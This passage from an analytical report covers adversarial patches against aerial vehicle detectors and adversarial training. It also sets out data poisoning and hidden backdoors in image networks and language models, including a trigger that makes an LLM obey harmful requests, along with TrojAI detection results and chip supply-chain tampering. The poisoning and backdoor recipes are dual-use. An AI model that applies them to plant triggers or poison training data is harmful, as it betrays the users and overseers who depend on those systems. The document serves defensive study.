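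Distance is a bigger problem for the attacker. At a typical resolution in the same study, each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a two-metre patch fills about 36 by 36 pixels and the camera averages out any finer detail. Doubling the drone's altitude leaves a quarter of those pixels. A patch on a roof also looks narrower as the drone moves away from directly overhead, and it is hardly visible from the side. Sun, shade and dust also change how the patch appears to the camera.

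Designers allow for this by optimising the pattern over many imagined views at once:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\, s\big(t(x, \delta)\big) \,\big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the pattern, $x$ is a picture of the vehicle without it, and $t$ adds the pattern to the picture with a random angle, size and lighting. $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over these random views, and $s$ is the network's score for the vehicle. The program adjusts the pattern to make the average score as low as possible.

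A patch made to work across many views has a weaker effect in any single view. In simulation, Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate printable patch for each of 24 frames, and every one defeated the network. A single printable patch for all vehicles, heights and positions succeeded in 41.7 percent of the same frames.

Versions of this method produced the two most famous demonstrations, the stop sign with stickers and the 3D-printed turtle. According to Andrew Ilyas, one of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology students who made the turtle in 2018, it was unclear until then whether pixel-level tricks were a problem for real vision systems or only a theoretical one. The demonstrations showed that the problem was real, but they used networks that are now long out of date and cameras close to the object, so they are weak evidence about how the method would work against a drone a hundred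 metres up.

### Printed patches seen from the air

Few teams have put printed patches on full-sized vehicles and filmed them from above, and two of the best-known trials came to opposite conclusions.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tested adversarial patches on three cars against YOLOv3, a common detector that they had retrained on overhead pictures of cars. They had full knowledge of the model and designed the patches with photographs of the same street and car park where they would run the test. They laid a paper patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on a car's roof, or three long strips on the ground around it, and filmed from a building at a height of 40 metres and from a drone at 60 metres.

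The detector's average confidence that a car was there fell by between 25 and 80 percent, depending on conditions. A roof patch on the white car lowered confidence by 80 percent on the shaded street but by only 25 percent in the sunny car park. Whether such a fall hides a car depends on the drone's cut-off, the confidence below which it ignores a detection. If a car normally scores 0.91, a 25 percent fall would bring it down to about 0.68. A drone with a cut-off of 0.8 would then ignore the car, while one with a cut-off of 0.5 would still report it. An army could lower the cut-off, but it would get more false alarms.

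*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a test in harder conditions. The researchers drove a Jeep around a property in the Californian desert while a drone followed it, mostly at 400 feet (about 120 metres). They recorded 22 videos, some with printed patches in the scene and some without, and ran them through four versions of another common detector. They found the physical patches "entirely ineffective". Lohn, one of the co-authors, had described attacks on learned systems as easy in his primer two years earlier.

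The drone flew at twice the height of the one in the car-park trial, and the team had designed its patches using existing collections of aerial images rather than pictures of the test site. Glare, dust and trees also interfered. An army at war would face conditions like these more often than those in the car park. But the detectors were not well suited to the desert, and the team judged some of its results by eye and did not try many settings systematically. It also tested only one Jeep, which is limited evidence for its broad conclusion that adversarial examples pose no serious threat to overhead detectors with the methods of the time.

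Recent work relies mostly on simulation. Shrestha and colleagues placed a two-metre patch on three vehicles in a computer-generated city and scored 2,534 views with eleven networks. Unlike many earlier studies, they compared every patch with an ordinary printed decal of the same size. Four of the networks draw boxes around vehicles, as the example drone's network does. The optimised patches made these four miss at most 2.6 percentage points more vehicles than the decals did. The difference was much larger for networks that label every pixel of a picture, and for one of them it was almost 60 points.

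In the simulation, the patch's effect also faded quickly with distance and viewing angle. Against one pixel-labelling network that the attackers knew completely, the patch succeeded in 69 percent of near-vertical views from 19 to 30 metres and in less than 4 percent from 50 to 63 metres. It never succeeded when the camera was more than 60 degrees away from vertical.

The same team stuck printed decals on die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances scaled to match the simulated altitudes. None of the 21 attacks in that range succeeded. After $n$ failures and no successes, the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95 percent confidence, is

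$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} = 1 - 0.05^{1/21} \approx 0.133$$

The simulation had predicted a rate of 0.121, so the test was too small to show any difference between simulation and reality. Shrestha and colleagues also warn against applying this limit to full-sized vehicles outdoors.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, show why the comparison with an ordinary object matters. They inserted patches digitally into pictures of a street. An optimised patch on the vehicles' roofs cut a standard measure of their detector's accuracy from 56 to 6 percent, but a patch of random colours also cut it to 20 percent. The paper's outdoor results come from Du and colleagues, so they are not a second field trial.

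Some designers cover the whole vehicle with a pattern, so that part of the pattern is visible from every side. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tested such patterns in a driving simulator, from eight elevation angles and at every two degrees around the car. The physical tests used 1:24 scale model cars.

A patch therefore seems most useful to an enemy who knows the model and the place, and who expects the drone to fly low. An attack drone does fly low in its last hundred metres, but it usually approaches at a slant, the worst angle for a pattern on a roof. Nobody seems to have published a test of a printed pattern against a real attack drone in flight.

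### What has happened in the field

In 2023 satellite photographs showed car tyres spread over the wings and bodies of Russian bombers at Engels air base. Many observers took them for improvised protection against explosive drones. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, offered another explanation, saying that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft from above with tyres on its wings.

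The photographs confirm that the tyres were there, but Russia has not explained them, and there is no public evidence that they ever made a weapon miss. Ukrainian drones struck several Russian air bases in June 2025, and footage showed tyres on some of the bombers they hit. Operators guided those drones at least partly by video, so the raid doesn't show whether tyres can fool a network. If the trick works, the Russians would not have to calculate anything, only guess that the network had learned from pictures of aircraft with clean outlines.

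Similar tricks worked in an American test described in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), a book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. Engineers spent six days training a robot to detect people, using US Marines who walked around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed himself in the branches of a fir tree. The system had learned to detect walking Marines, and it failed to recognise them when they moved differently or were hidden or disguised.

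Scharre heard the story from a Pentagon research official, and no error rates were published. The detector had also been trained for only a week and was not a finished product. The test still helps show how little effort an attack can take, because the Marines had no copy of the model and needed only a box and a tree. Apruzzese and colleagues found that phishers also prefer simple tricks.

At the conference that Breaking Defense covered in 2019, Nick Wager of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency said that a machine is "easier to defeat than a human". That was true of the robot in Scharre's story, since a person would have noticed the giggling from the cardboard box, or at least its movement. But people can easily be deceived too. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that Ukraine's wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles,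 according to Ukrainian officials. Russian drone operators had seen the copies on video and reported them as real. A network trained on pictures of real launchers might well make the same mistake, although Bondar's CSIS report says Ukrainian software can identify some decoys that deceive people.

### Camouflage, foil and flares

Militaries deceived sensors long before sensors used trained models. In July 1943, British bombers on their way to Hamburg dropped strips of foil cut to about half the wavelength of the German radars that directed the guns. Each strip returned a strong echo, filling the radar screens with false aircraft. Early heat-seeking missiles steered towards the hottest thing in view, so they could follow a flare or even the sun.

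These attacks resemble attacks on a model. The British had to know the radar's wavelength, which a captured radar revealed, just as a captured drone reveals its model's weights. The same foil then worked against every radar of that type, much as one pattern can work against a whole fleet of drones that carry the same weights.

Conventional electronics and learned systems differ most in how they can be repaired. Engineers could explain why foil fooled a radar, and the explanation suggested a remedy. Foil slows to the speed of the wind within seconds, while an aircraft keeps moving, so a radar that measures speed can tell them apart. Engineers designed later heat-seeking missiles to tell a flare from an engine by the proportions of short and long infrared waves each gives off. Attackers found ways round these remedies too, but the engineers knew which trick each remedy stopped and why.

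When a network misses a truck with a striped roof, engineers can't tell why from its weights. As with the plastic sheeting in Zaporizhzhia, they can retrain the network but can't be sure that a slightly different pattern won't fool it. Bruce Draper, who managed a Pentagon research programme on such attacks, told Communications of the ACM that it is no shock that artificial systems can be fooled, but people are surprised that they are fooled by different things than humans are. His predecessor, Hava Siegelmann, describes a vision system that mistook a tank covered in tiny pictures of cows for a herd of cows. No human lookout would make that mistake, so a designer is unlikely to think of testing for it.

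A learned detector defeats some older tricks. A bonfire can attract a seeker that detects only heat, but it should not attract a network that has learned the shape of a tank. The enemy must also imitate or hide that shape, which takes more work.

Ordinary camouflage hides an object's shape and requires no knowledge of the model. Hartnett and colleagues point out that cheap ways to hide vehicles and to create false ones already exist, so an adversarial patch would be most interesting if it did better. Du and colleagues compared their patches with random patterns but not with a camouflage net. A net also hides a truck from people, whereas bright blotches on its roof may catch their attention. *VFACamou* (2026) tries to remove this drawback with patterned clothing that blends into its surroundings, to hide soldiers from both a drone's neural network and anyone watching the video. It reports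 lower detection rates with several detectors.

### Adversarial training and its price

The best-tested way to harden a network is adversarial training, in which engineers attack their own network while they train it:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L(w, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part looks for the change $\delta$ that raises the error most without altering any pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. The outer part then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered pictures. The program repeats both parts throughout training, so the attacks adapt as the network improves.

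Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version of this training on their digit-reading network, and its error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped, as expected, because random changes tend to cancel out. The hardened network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4 percent, so a filter that discards low-confidence answers would let many of those mistakes through.

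These figures are for an attacker who applies the formula once. An attacker can also take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained networks to resist this multi-step attack, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They let the attacker change each pixel by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Network | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct under attack |
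|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Hardening the network lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures by about eight percentage points. Training also took several times as much computing, because every step included an attack. Hardening is a poor choice for a reconnaissance drone if most of the trucks it sees are unpainted, since the drone would miss more of those while missing fewer painted ones.

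Later networks have reduced this loss of accuracy. RobustBench, a public ranking of hardened networks, tests them all with the same set of strong attacks, because many earlier defences had looked good only against weak ones. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under these attacks and about 94 percent on unaltered pictures, using very large networks and a great many artificial training pictures. They estimated that further scaling would slowly raise the score under attack towards a ceiling of about 90 percent, close to what people achieved on the attacked pictures. The score had risen from 46 to 74 percent in seven years, but on tiny pictures and with a limit on how much the attacker could change each pixel.

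A real enemy doesn't have to obey the limit on each pixel. A patch covers a small part of the picture but can change that part as much as its designer likes. Lohn warns that a defence may work against changes measured one way and fail against changes measured another. Engineers can also add patches to the training pictures, but they have to guess the sizes and positions, and that training would not have prepared the robot for the somersaults.

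Model size is another difficulty for drones. Goodfellow and colleagues enlarged each layer of their network almost sevenfold to get their best results, and the most robust networks since then have also been large, but a small drone's computer has little room for them. Lohn adds that retraining a model takes more resources than finding a new attack on it, which keeps the defender permanently behind the attacker unless something outside the model limits the damage.

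### Other sensors and human checks

Lohn expects protection to come mainly from the system around the model. Stickers that make a car's network misread a stop sign may not cause a crash, because the car can still stop if its laser detects crossing traffic or its map shows an intersection.

*When appearance and motion disagree* applies the same reasoning to boats. A pattern on the hull may hide a boat from the camera, but radar still tracks it. A simple rule can raise an alarm when a radar track has no matching camera detection, in which case the pattern draws attention to the boat. The greater danger, according to the paper, is a hostile boat physically disguised as a harmless one. Both sensors would detect it, but the camera would mislabel it.

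How much a second sensor helps depends on how the system combines the two. Suppose that an enemy's pattern makes the camera miss a truck 20 percent of the time and that radar misses it 10 percent of the time, independently. If the system reports a truck whenever either sensor finds one, it misses

$$0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$$

or 2 percent of trucks. If it waits for both to agree, it misses

$$1 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.28$$

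or 28 percent, more than with the camera alone. The first rule produces more false alarms, which is why designers of weapons may prefer the second. An attacker who wants to hide then has to fool only one sensor.

The two sensors may also fail together if an enemy covers the truck with a net that hides it from cameras and weakens its radar echo. Each additional sensor also gives the enemy another place to feed in false data. Shane Shaneman, the Carnegie Mellon researcher who wanted models to keep changing, told the 2019 conference that a modern F-16 engine has some 5,000 sensors and that each is a "potential injection point". Extra sensors make deception harder only if the enemy has to deceive several of them at once.

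The example drone has one camera, and a radar would add weight and cost. The drone could still compare successive frames as it flies, as Woo and Lee suggest. A patch that works from straight above may fail a few seconds later from another angle, and a truck that disappears and reappears is suspicious. This check takes some computing but no new hardware, although it would not help against a pattern that works from every angle.

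Human checks catch false detections more easily than missed ones. If the drone reports a painted sheet as a truck, the operator can look at the picture and reject it, unless the sheet fools him too. But when the network misses a truck, it sends no picture for the operator to check. To catch misses, somebody would have to watch all the video, which is the work the network was supposed to save.

Attack drones with onboard guidance lose even the first kind of check at the end of the flight. The pilot approves the target before the Lupynis takes over for its last 500 metres. If the software then loses the car behind a patterned sheet or locks onto something next to it, the pilot can correct it only if the radio link still works.

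## Poisoned training data and hidden backdoors

A painted pattern exploits mistakes a network has already learned. An enemy who can influence the training data can teach the network a new mistake and choose the mark that triggers it. Conventional electronics have no training data, so the nearest equivalent is a programmer who hides a malicious function in the code. The programmer needs access to that code, and a reviewer may find the function by reading it. Poisoning a training set may only require supplying some pictures, and nobody can find the backdoor by reading the network's weights.

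### From marked pictures to a missed truck

The cruder kind of poisoning makes a model worse at its whole job. If an attacker relabels thousands of truck pictures as "nothing", the network will start to miss trucks in general. The attacker has to relabel many pictures because the network also learns from all the correct labels. Engineers will probably notice the damage when they test the network on pictures the attacker hasn't altered. Gradual poisoning of a model that keeps learning is harder to notice. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of spammers who slowly change what Gmail's filter classifies as spam.

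A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen sign, called the trigger, is present. Suppose that the army trains the example drone's network on 50,000 aerial pictures. An attacker who can reach the collection picks 200 pictures of trucks, pastes a white triangle onto each truck's roof, and changes the label to "nothing". The training program then reduces the sum of two errors:

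$$\sum_{\text{49,800 clean}} L(w, x, y) \;+\; \sum_{\text{200 marked}} L(w, x_{\triangle}, \text{nothing})$$

Training on the clean pictures pushes the weights towards detecting trucks, and training on the marked ones pushes them towards ignoring trucks with a triangle. A network with enough weights can learn to do both, since no clean picture contains a triangle and the two hardly conflict.

The engineers test the network on pictures they had set aside. If none of those has a triangle, the network scores as well as one trained on clean data. They approve it, record its fingerprint and load it onto every drone. The fingerprint will always match, because the approved version already contains the backdoor. Months later, the enemy paints white triangles on its trucks. The network gives a marked truck a score of 0.1 instead of 0.95, the filtering rule discards the box, and the operator sees an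 empty road. The drone still reports trucks without triangles, so nobody has a reason to suspect a problem.

Researchers have built backdoors much like this one. Johns Hopkins APL's *APL and the Intelligence Community Tackle Malware in the Age of AI* describes a network that labelled a person a teddy bear when he wore a black and white sticker. The same sticker on a chair had no effect. A researcher at the laboratory had trained the backdoor into the network within hours. Reese and colleagues show a network that fails to detect a zebra with a trigger patch on it but detects all the other zebras in the picture. They also made triggers that work only in one colour or in one position on the object, which a technician testing random marks would be unlikely to find.

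An attacker who poisons the training data has an easier job on the day of battle than one who paints a patch to fool an unpoisoned network. He chooses the mark first and trains the network to react to it, so he can pick a large, plain shape that the network should still detect despite distance, dust and poor printing. He also doesn't need a copy of the network's weights. But he has to act long before the battle, and he can't be sure that the army will use the data he has poisoned.

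Checking the labels may not expose an attacker. Reese and colleagues review a 2018 attack, known as Poison Frogs, in which no single training picture looked suspicious or resembled the trigger. Another attack used ordinary features, such as a red car, as triggers. Its designers mislabelled some pictures but altered none, so a search for pasted marks would find nothing.

### How much data an attacker needs

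In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted backdoors in image-recognition networks, first with handwritten digits and then with American traffic signs. They were concerned that customers who pay somebody else to train a network could receive one that is highly accurate in their own tests but misbehaves on inputs the trainer has chosen. The backdoor could survive retraining for another task. However, a dishonest trainer can add as many marked pictures to the training data as he likes, so this work left open how few an outsider would need to plant a backdoor.

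An outsider can sometimes get pictures into a training collection by buying web domains. Many large collections consist of captions and web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. If a domain has expired, its new owner can put different pictures at the old addresses. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) found that anyone could buy enough expired domains to control a modest fraction of several popular collections. It found no signs that attackers were already doing this.

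Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, for example 0.1 percent. For a language model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Poisoning would get harder as models grew, because larger models train on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights) from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. For the two smaller sizes, they also varied the amount of clean text. They trained every combination three times, for 72 models in total. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred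 random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing each token from 50 equally likely ones. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 100 documents they saw no success. With 250, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. For the largest model, those documents made up

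$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

of the training text. Its owner would have to find one poisoned document among about 620,000 of the same length.

The team also tried other behaviours, with other models:

| Experiment | Models | What the trigger caused |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Four sizes, 600 million to 13 billion parameters | Gibberish |
| Resuming training from the halfway point | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | A switch from English to German |
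| Fine-tuning (further training on a small, selected set) | Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Answers to harmful requests that the model otherwise refused |

In each case, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, so an owner can't rely on a huge training set to dilute them.

The figure of 250 applies only to the gibberish. None of these models learned from 250 documents to falsify an intelligence summary or leak a file, and such behaviour might take many more. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened the switch to German. An earlier experiment that Reese and colleagues describe poisoned 0.1 percent of a model's training text to produce four different effects. Three survived the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, but the fourth, obedience to harmful requests, survived less well. The figure of 250 can't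 be applied to image networks either, so the army can't use it to judge whether 200 white triangles would be enough.

### The proof that some backdoors cannot be found

A backdoor passes ordinary tests, so an army would want a special test that finds it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, proves that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no test can find in a realistic amount of computing time.

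The first construction uses a digital signature, a method of proving who wrote a message. Whoever holds a secret key can calculate a short code $\sigma$ that fits a message $m$. Anyone can check the fit with a public key, but nobody can produce a fitting code without the secret one. The trainer takes an honest model $h$ and adds such a check:

$$\tilde{h}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's answer} & \text{if } \sigma(x) \text{ fits } m(x) \\ h(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

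In this kind of backdoor, the model treats some details of the input $x$ as the message and others as the code. In an ordinary input the code doesn't match the message, so the model gives its normal answer. The attacker can trigger the backdoor by altering an input slightly so that the two match. A tester who can only send inputs and watch the outputs could run a billion tests without triggering it, because finding a matching code amounts to forging a signature.

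An inspector who opens the model might notice the added check, so Goldwasser and colleagues also designed a backdoor that withstands inspection. It works for learning over random features, a simple method that draws some of the model's numbers at random and trains the rest. The attacker uses the prescribed program and data but draws the "random" numbers so that they hide a secret pattern. Even with all the weights and training data, the inspector cannot tell these numbers from truly random ones.

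Both designs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a realistic time. Nobody has proved this, but much of modern encryption relies on similar assumptions, and few cryptographers expect them to fail.

Neither design in the proof fits the example drone well. The first needs an exact code in the input, and the blur and noise of a camera a hundred metres up would probably ruin a code painted on a roof. That design suits models that read exact digital data, such as files or network traffic. The second does not cover ordinary training, which produces most object detectors. Both designs also require control of the training itself or its random numbers, which an enemy who only adds pictures to the training data does not have.

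Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned examples can't get this kind of protection. If the training program can learn the trigger rule from the attacker's labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same program and recover the rule. A rule too hard for the defender to learn this way is also too hard for the attacker to install. Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's and defender's success rose together, and with a much harder rule neither did better than chance.

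The defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor and inputs that don't, and he has to know which are which. These examples are hard to get, and Kaneko accepts that an attacker can make them scarce. An army might get its first ones after a failure, from recordings of trucks that its drones missed. Kaneko's result also doesn't help anyone find out whether a model has a backdoor.

### The search for backdoors in 19,264 models

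IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to find backdoors, which it calls trojans. The programme focused on finished models because buyers often have no access to the training data or process. A test team led by the US standards institute, NIST, trained 19,264 models and gave about half of them backdoors. Research groups wrote programs to detect which models had backdoors, and NIST tested these programs on models the groups had not seen. The models classified traffic signs, detected objects, answered questions, recognised malware and steered simulated agents. The largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

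The groups ended up with two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast and works best on small models, provided that the defender has similar models to compare. Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that pushes the model towards one answer. It takes much more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful method in the programme's final report.

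They scored detectors mainly by the AUC, the probability that a detector finds a random backdoored model more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The best results for trigger inversion in some of the rounds were:

| Task of the tested models | Date of round | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Answering questions | September 2021 | 0.92 |
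| Detecting objects | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Detecting objects | February 2023 | 0.93 |
| Steering a simulated agent | July 2023 | 1.00 |
| Spotting malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Writing text (language models) | April 2024 | 1.00 |

The scores for object detection are encouraging for the example drone, but real use would be harder because few of the models an army receives are likely to have backdoors. Suppose that one in 100 does, and that a detector catches 90 percent of those but also flags 10 percent of the clean ones. The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is then

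$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.1} \approx 0.083$$

or one in twelve. The army would discard or re-examine eleven good models for each bad one.

Detectors also did worse on models unlike those they had been built for. One form of weight analysis scored 0.96 on the object-detection models from August 2022 but 0.52, hardly better than guessing, on those from February 2023, which had more varied triggers. When the test team ran detectors from three early image rounds on models from the other rounds, many did well only in their own round, though some groups' later detectors generalized better. The groups had to do much new work to move from images to text.

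The perfect score for language models came from a test set of only 12 models, and their backdoors were easy to find. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and the poisoned model tended to complete the phrase as soon as it saw the first word. The test team later tried the four best detectors on language models whose triggers worked less reliably. Some detectors did much worse, and the worst performed about as well as chance. In a similar trial with question-answering models, unreliable triggers made little difference to detection, so it isn't clear how much an attacker gains by accepting a backdoor that works only some of the time.

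Detectors also raised false alarms on networks that had no backdoor. A detector can mistake a shortcut that a network has learned on its own, such as recognising wolves by the snow around them, for a planted trigger. An enemy could exploit that shortcut too, so a false alarm can still reveal a real weakness.

Removing a backdoor proved harder than finding one. In a test on image classifiers, cutting out suspicious weights left the triggers working 24 percent of the time and reduced the accuracy of networks that had never had a backdoor to 51 percent. The best method lowered the triggers' success to 7 percent and kept accuracy above 95 percent, but its designers had trained it on a large set of networks with known backdoors, which an army may not have. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is an unsolved problem, and that the usual detection methods are obsolete for large language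 models because these have so many possible inputs. Their conclusion about language models goes further than their measurements, since they tested no model above 9 billion parameters, but today's largest models are unlikely to be easier to inspect.

### How exposed military data are

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an enemy poisoning the training data of a military model. This is weak evidence of safety, because an army might hide such a case or never discover it. Civilian experience is a little more informative. Reese and colleagues wrote that hidden triggers were not being seen outside research, and they found no coordinated attack when they ran their detectors on models from a public repository.

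Classified pictures are the best protected, since an outsider can't add images to a closed archive by buying a web domain. An insider could still add them, and would know which pictures the engineers use for testing. Reese and colleagues mention a report that an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance sabotaged the training of a model, though few details are public. But secrecy also limits the number of people who can check the collection.

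Maven needed people to label millions of pictures. A dishonest labeller could plant a backdoor without altering any of the pictures, by marking every truck with a certain kind of tarpaulin as "nothing". Souly and colleagues point out that outside contractors often supply data for fine-tuning and that an enemy could infiltrate them, but they add that researchers have studied the practicality of this less than that of poisoning the web. Having two people label each picture independently would expose a dishonest labeller acting alone, but would roughly double the cost of labelling.

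Armies have the least control over public data. The commercial language models on GenAI.mil were trained on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, and Ukraine retrains public models on its combat data. An army that starts from such a model inherits any backdoor in it, and retraining on its own clean data may weaken the backdoor without removing it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI companies that expect attacks by hostile states, would require them to hold all outside data in an isolated area until both a program and a person had checked it. According to the draft, even the best available checks are insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

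Some military models learn from data that the enemy produces. Whyte (2020), in *Poison, Persistence, and Cascade Effects*, expects AI-based defences of military networks to be vulnerable to poisoning. A program that learns to recognise normal traffic will learn partly from an intruder's traffic if he is patient enough to make it look routine. Whyte argues from likely developments rather than recorded attacks.

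Reconnaissance drones have the same problem, because the enemy decides what they see. Suppose the enemy drives civilian vans with white triangles on their roofs past a drone for several weeks. At 30 frames per second, ten seconds of video of one van gives 300 pictures. The analysts correctly label the vans as "nothing", and the army retrains its network on the new pictures. The network may learn that a triangle means "nothing", in which case the enemy can hide trucks by painting triangles on them. A review of the labels would find no mistakes.

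He may still fail, because the network has also learned the shape of a truck from thousands of other pictures, which may outweigh the triangle, and because he doesn't know which footage the army will keep. The army can make the trick harder by limiting how many frames it takes from any one place or flight, and by pasting the markings it has seen on vans onto pictures of trucks before it approves the retrained network.

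## Compromised chips, software and pretrained models

The army that uses the example drone makes very few of its parts. One company designs the processor and another manufactures it. Volunteers maintain much of the software, and the network probably began as a public model trained by someone else. In a supply-chain attack, an enemy compromises one of these components before the army receives it. Conventional electronics face the same threat as learned systems, and for chips and firmware the risk is about the same for both.

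| Component | Who could alter it | A check that could reveal it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | Designer, factory, packaging firm, reseller | Opening sample chips and comparing them with a genuine one | A tiny extra circuit, or a bad chip outside the sample |
| Firmware | Device maker, reseller, depot staff | The maker's digital signature, verified at start-up | Malicious code that the maker signed |
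| Code libraries | Maintainers, or anyone who steals their passwords | Scanning each release before installing it | A function hidden among millions of lines |
| Pretrained model | Its publisher, or the publisher of a model it descends from | A file scan and a backdoor detector | Behaviour that the detector was not built for |
| Fine-tuning | The contractor and its staff | Tests on pictures the contractor has never seen | A trigger that those pictures don't contain |
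| Updates | Anyone who controls the server that builds or distributes them | A signature, and a trial on a few drones | Code inserted before signing that stays inactive during the trial |

### Counterfeit parts in American weapons

In May 2012 the US Senate Armed Services Committee (2012) published the results of a year-long investigation into counterfeit electronics in military equipment. GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) defines a counterfeit generally as a part whose identity or pedigree somebody has misrepresented, such as a used chip sold as new. The committee found about 1,800 suspected cases involving more than a million parts. It traced well over 100 of the cases through the supply chain, and more than 70 percent of the suspect parts in them came from China. One company in Shenzhen supplied about 84,000 suspect parts, some of which ended up in collision-avoidance systems intended for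 the Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone.

Parts often passed through so many dealers that the final buyer did not know where they came from. Some suspect parts in filters for a Navy helicopter had changed hands five times before a subcontractor bought them. Neither the Pentagon nor Raytheon, the main contractor, knew their origin until the committee investigated. Suspect parts also reached the mission computers of THAAD, a missile that shoots down other missiles. The Missile Defense Agency said that if those parts had failed, the missile would probably have failed too.

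Some companies dissolved the markings on a chip or opened it to look at the circuit, while others only checked that it worked. In one case, a Chinese supplier chose 18 memory chips for the buyer's distributor to test. They were genuine, and the supplier then sold the company more than 10,000 chips without another independent test. Even a random sample would have been weak protection. If one percent of a delivery is bad, the chance that 18 randomly chosen chips are all good is

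$$0.99^{18} \approx 0.83$$

An enemy who slips a few altered chips into an otherwise genuine delivery would therefore usually get past such a test, and an altered chip that works normally would pass even if the testers picked it.

The committee was dealing with fraud, and its conclusions include no mention of parts altered to spy or fail on command. But a saboteur could use the same dealers, and the victims might not warn each other. In 2009 and 2010, companies and agencies filed only 271 reports in the shared database of suspect parts, and most of the 1,800 cases seem never to have been reported to the Pentagon or the police.

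### The ProASIC3 dispute

The same month, a draft paper leaked that seemed to describe deliberate tampering. Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip*, examined the ProASIC3, a chip sold by the American company Microsemi. Customers configure its circuits after buying it and can lock the configuration to stop others copying or changing it. The researchers extracted a secret key by analysing signals the chip gave off as it worked. They reported that anyone with this key could switch off the chip's protections, read or rewrite its configuration, or destroy it.

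News reports claimed that Chinese manufacturers had planted the backdoor. Robert Graham of Errata Security disputed this in *Bogus story* (2012). He explained that chips normally contain a debugging connection, which makers leave in because changing a chip's design is expensive. Some makers protect it with a key that only they know. Graham thought it very unlikely that a factory had added such a complicated function, although it might have switched on one that the designers had meant to disable. He added that the "military" version of the chip differed from the ordinary one mainly in tolerating higher temperatures.

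In *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Skorobogatov denied ever accusing China. However, an earlier letter to officials, which he published on the same page, stressed that the chip was made there and compared the backdoor to an advanced version of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Microsemi replied that the chip had "no designed feature" for getting round a customer's security, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Chip Maker Comments on Backdoor Found on Chip*. It also said that the attack required a physical connection to the chip and that the company had been unable to verify the claims. Skorobogatov later wrote that Microsemi had confirmed that the feature was the factory's test interface.

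Graham was probably right about the motive, since nobody has published evidence of sabotage. But an enemy who captures a drone containing such a chip can use a test interface as well as a deliberate backdoor. Microsemi couldn't remove the feature with an update, because it was part of the silicon. Skorobogatov wrote that owners could only make the attack slower and more expensive until a redesigned chip replaced the old one.

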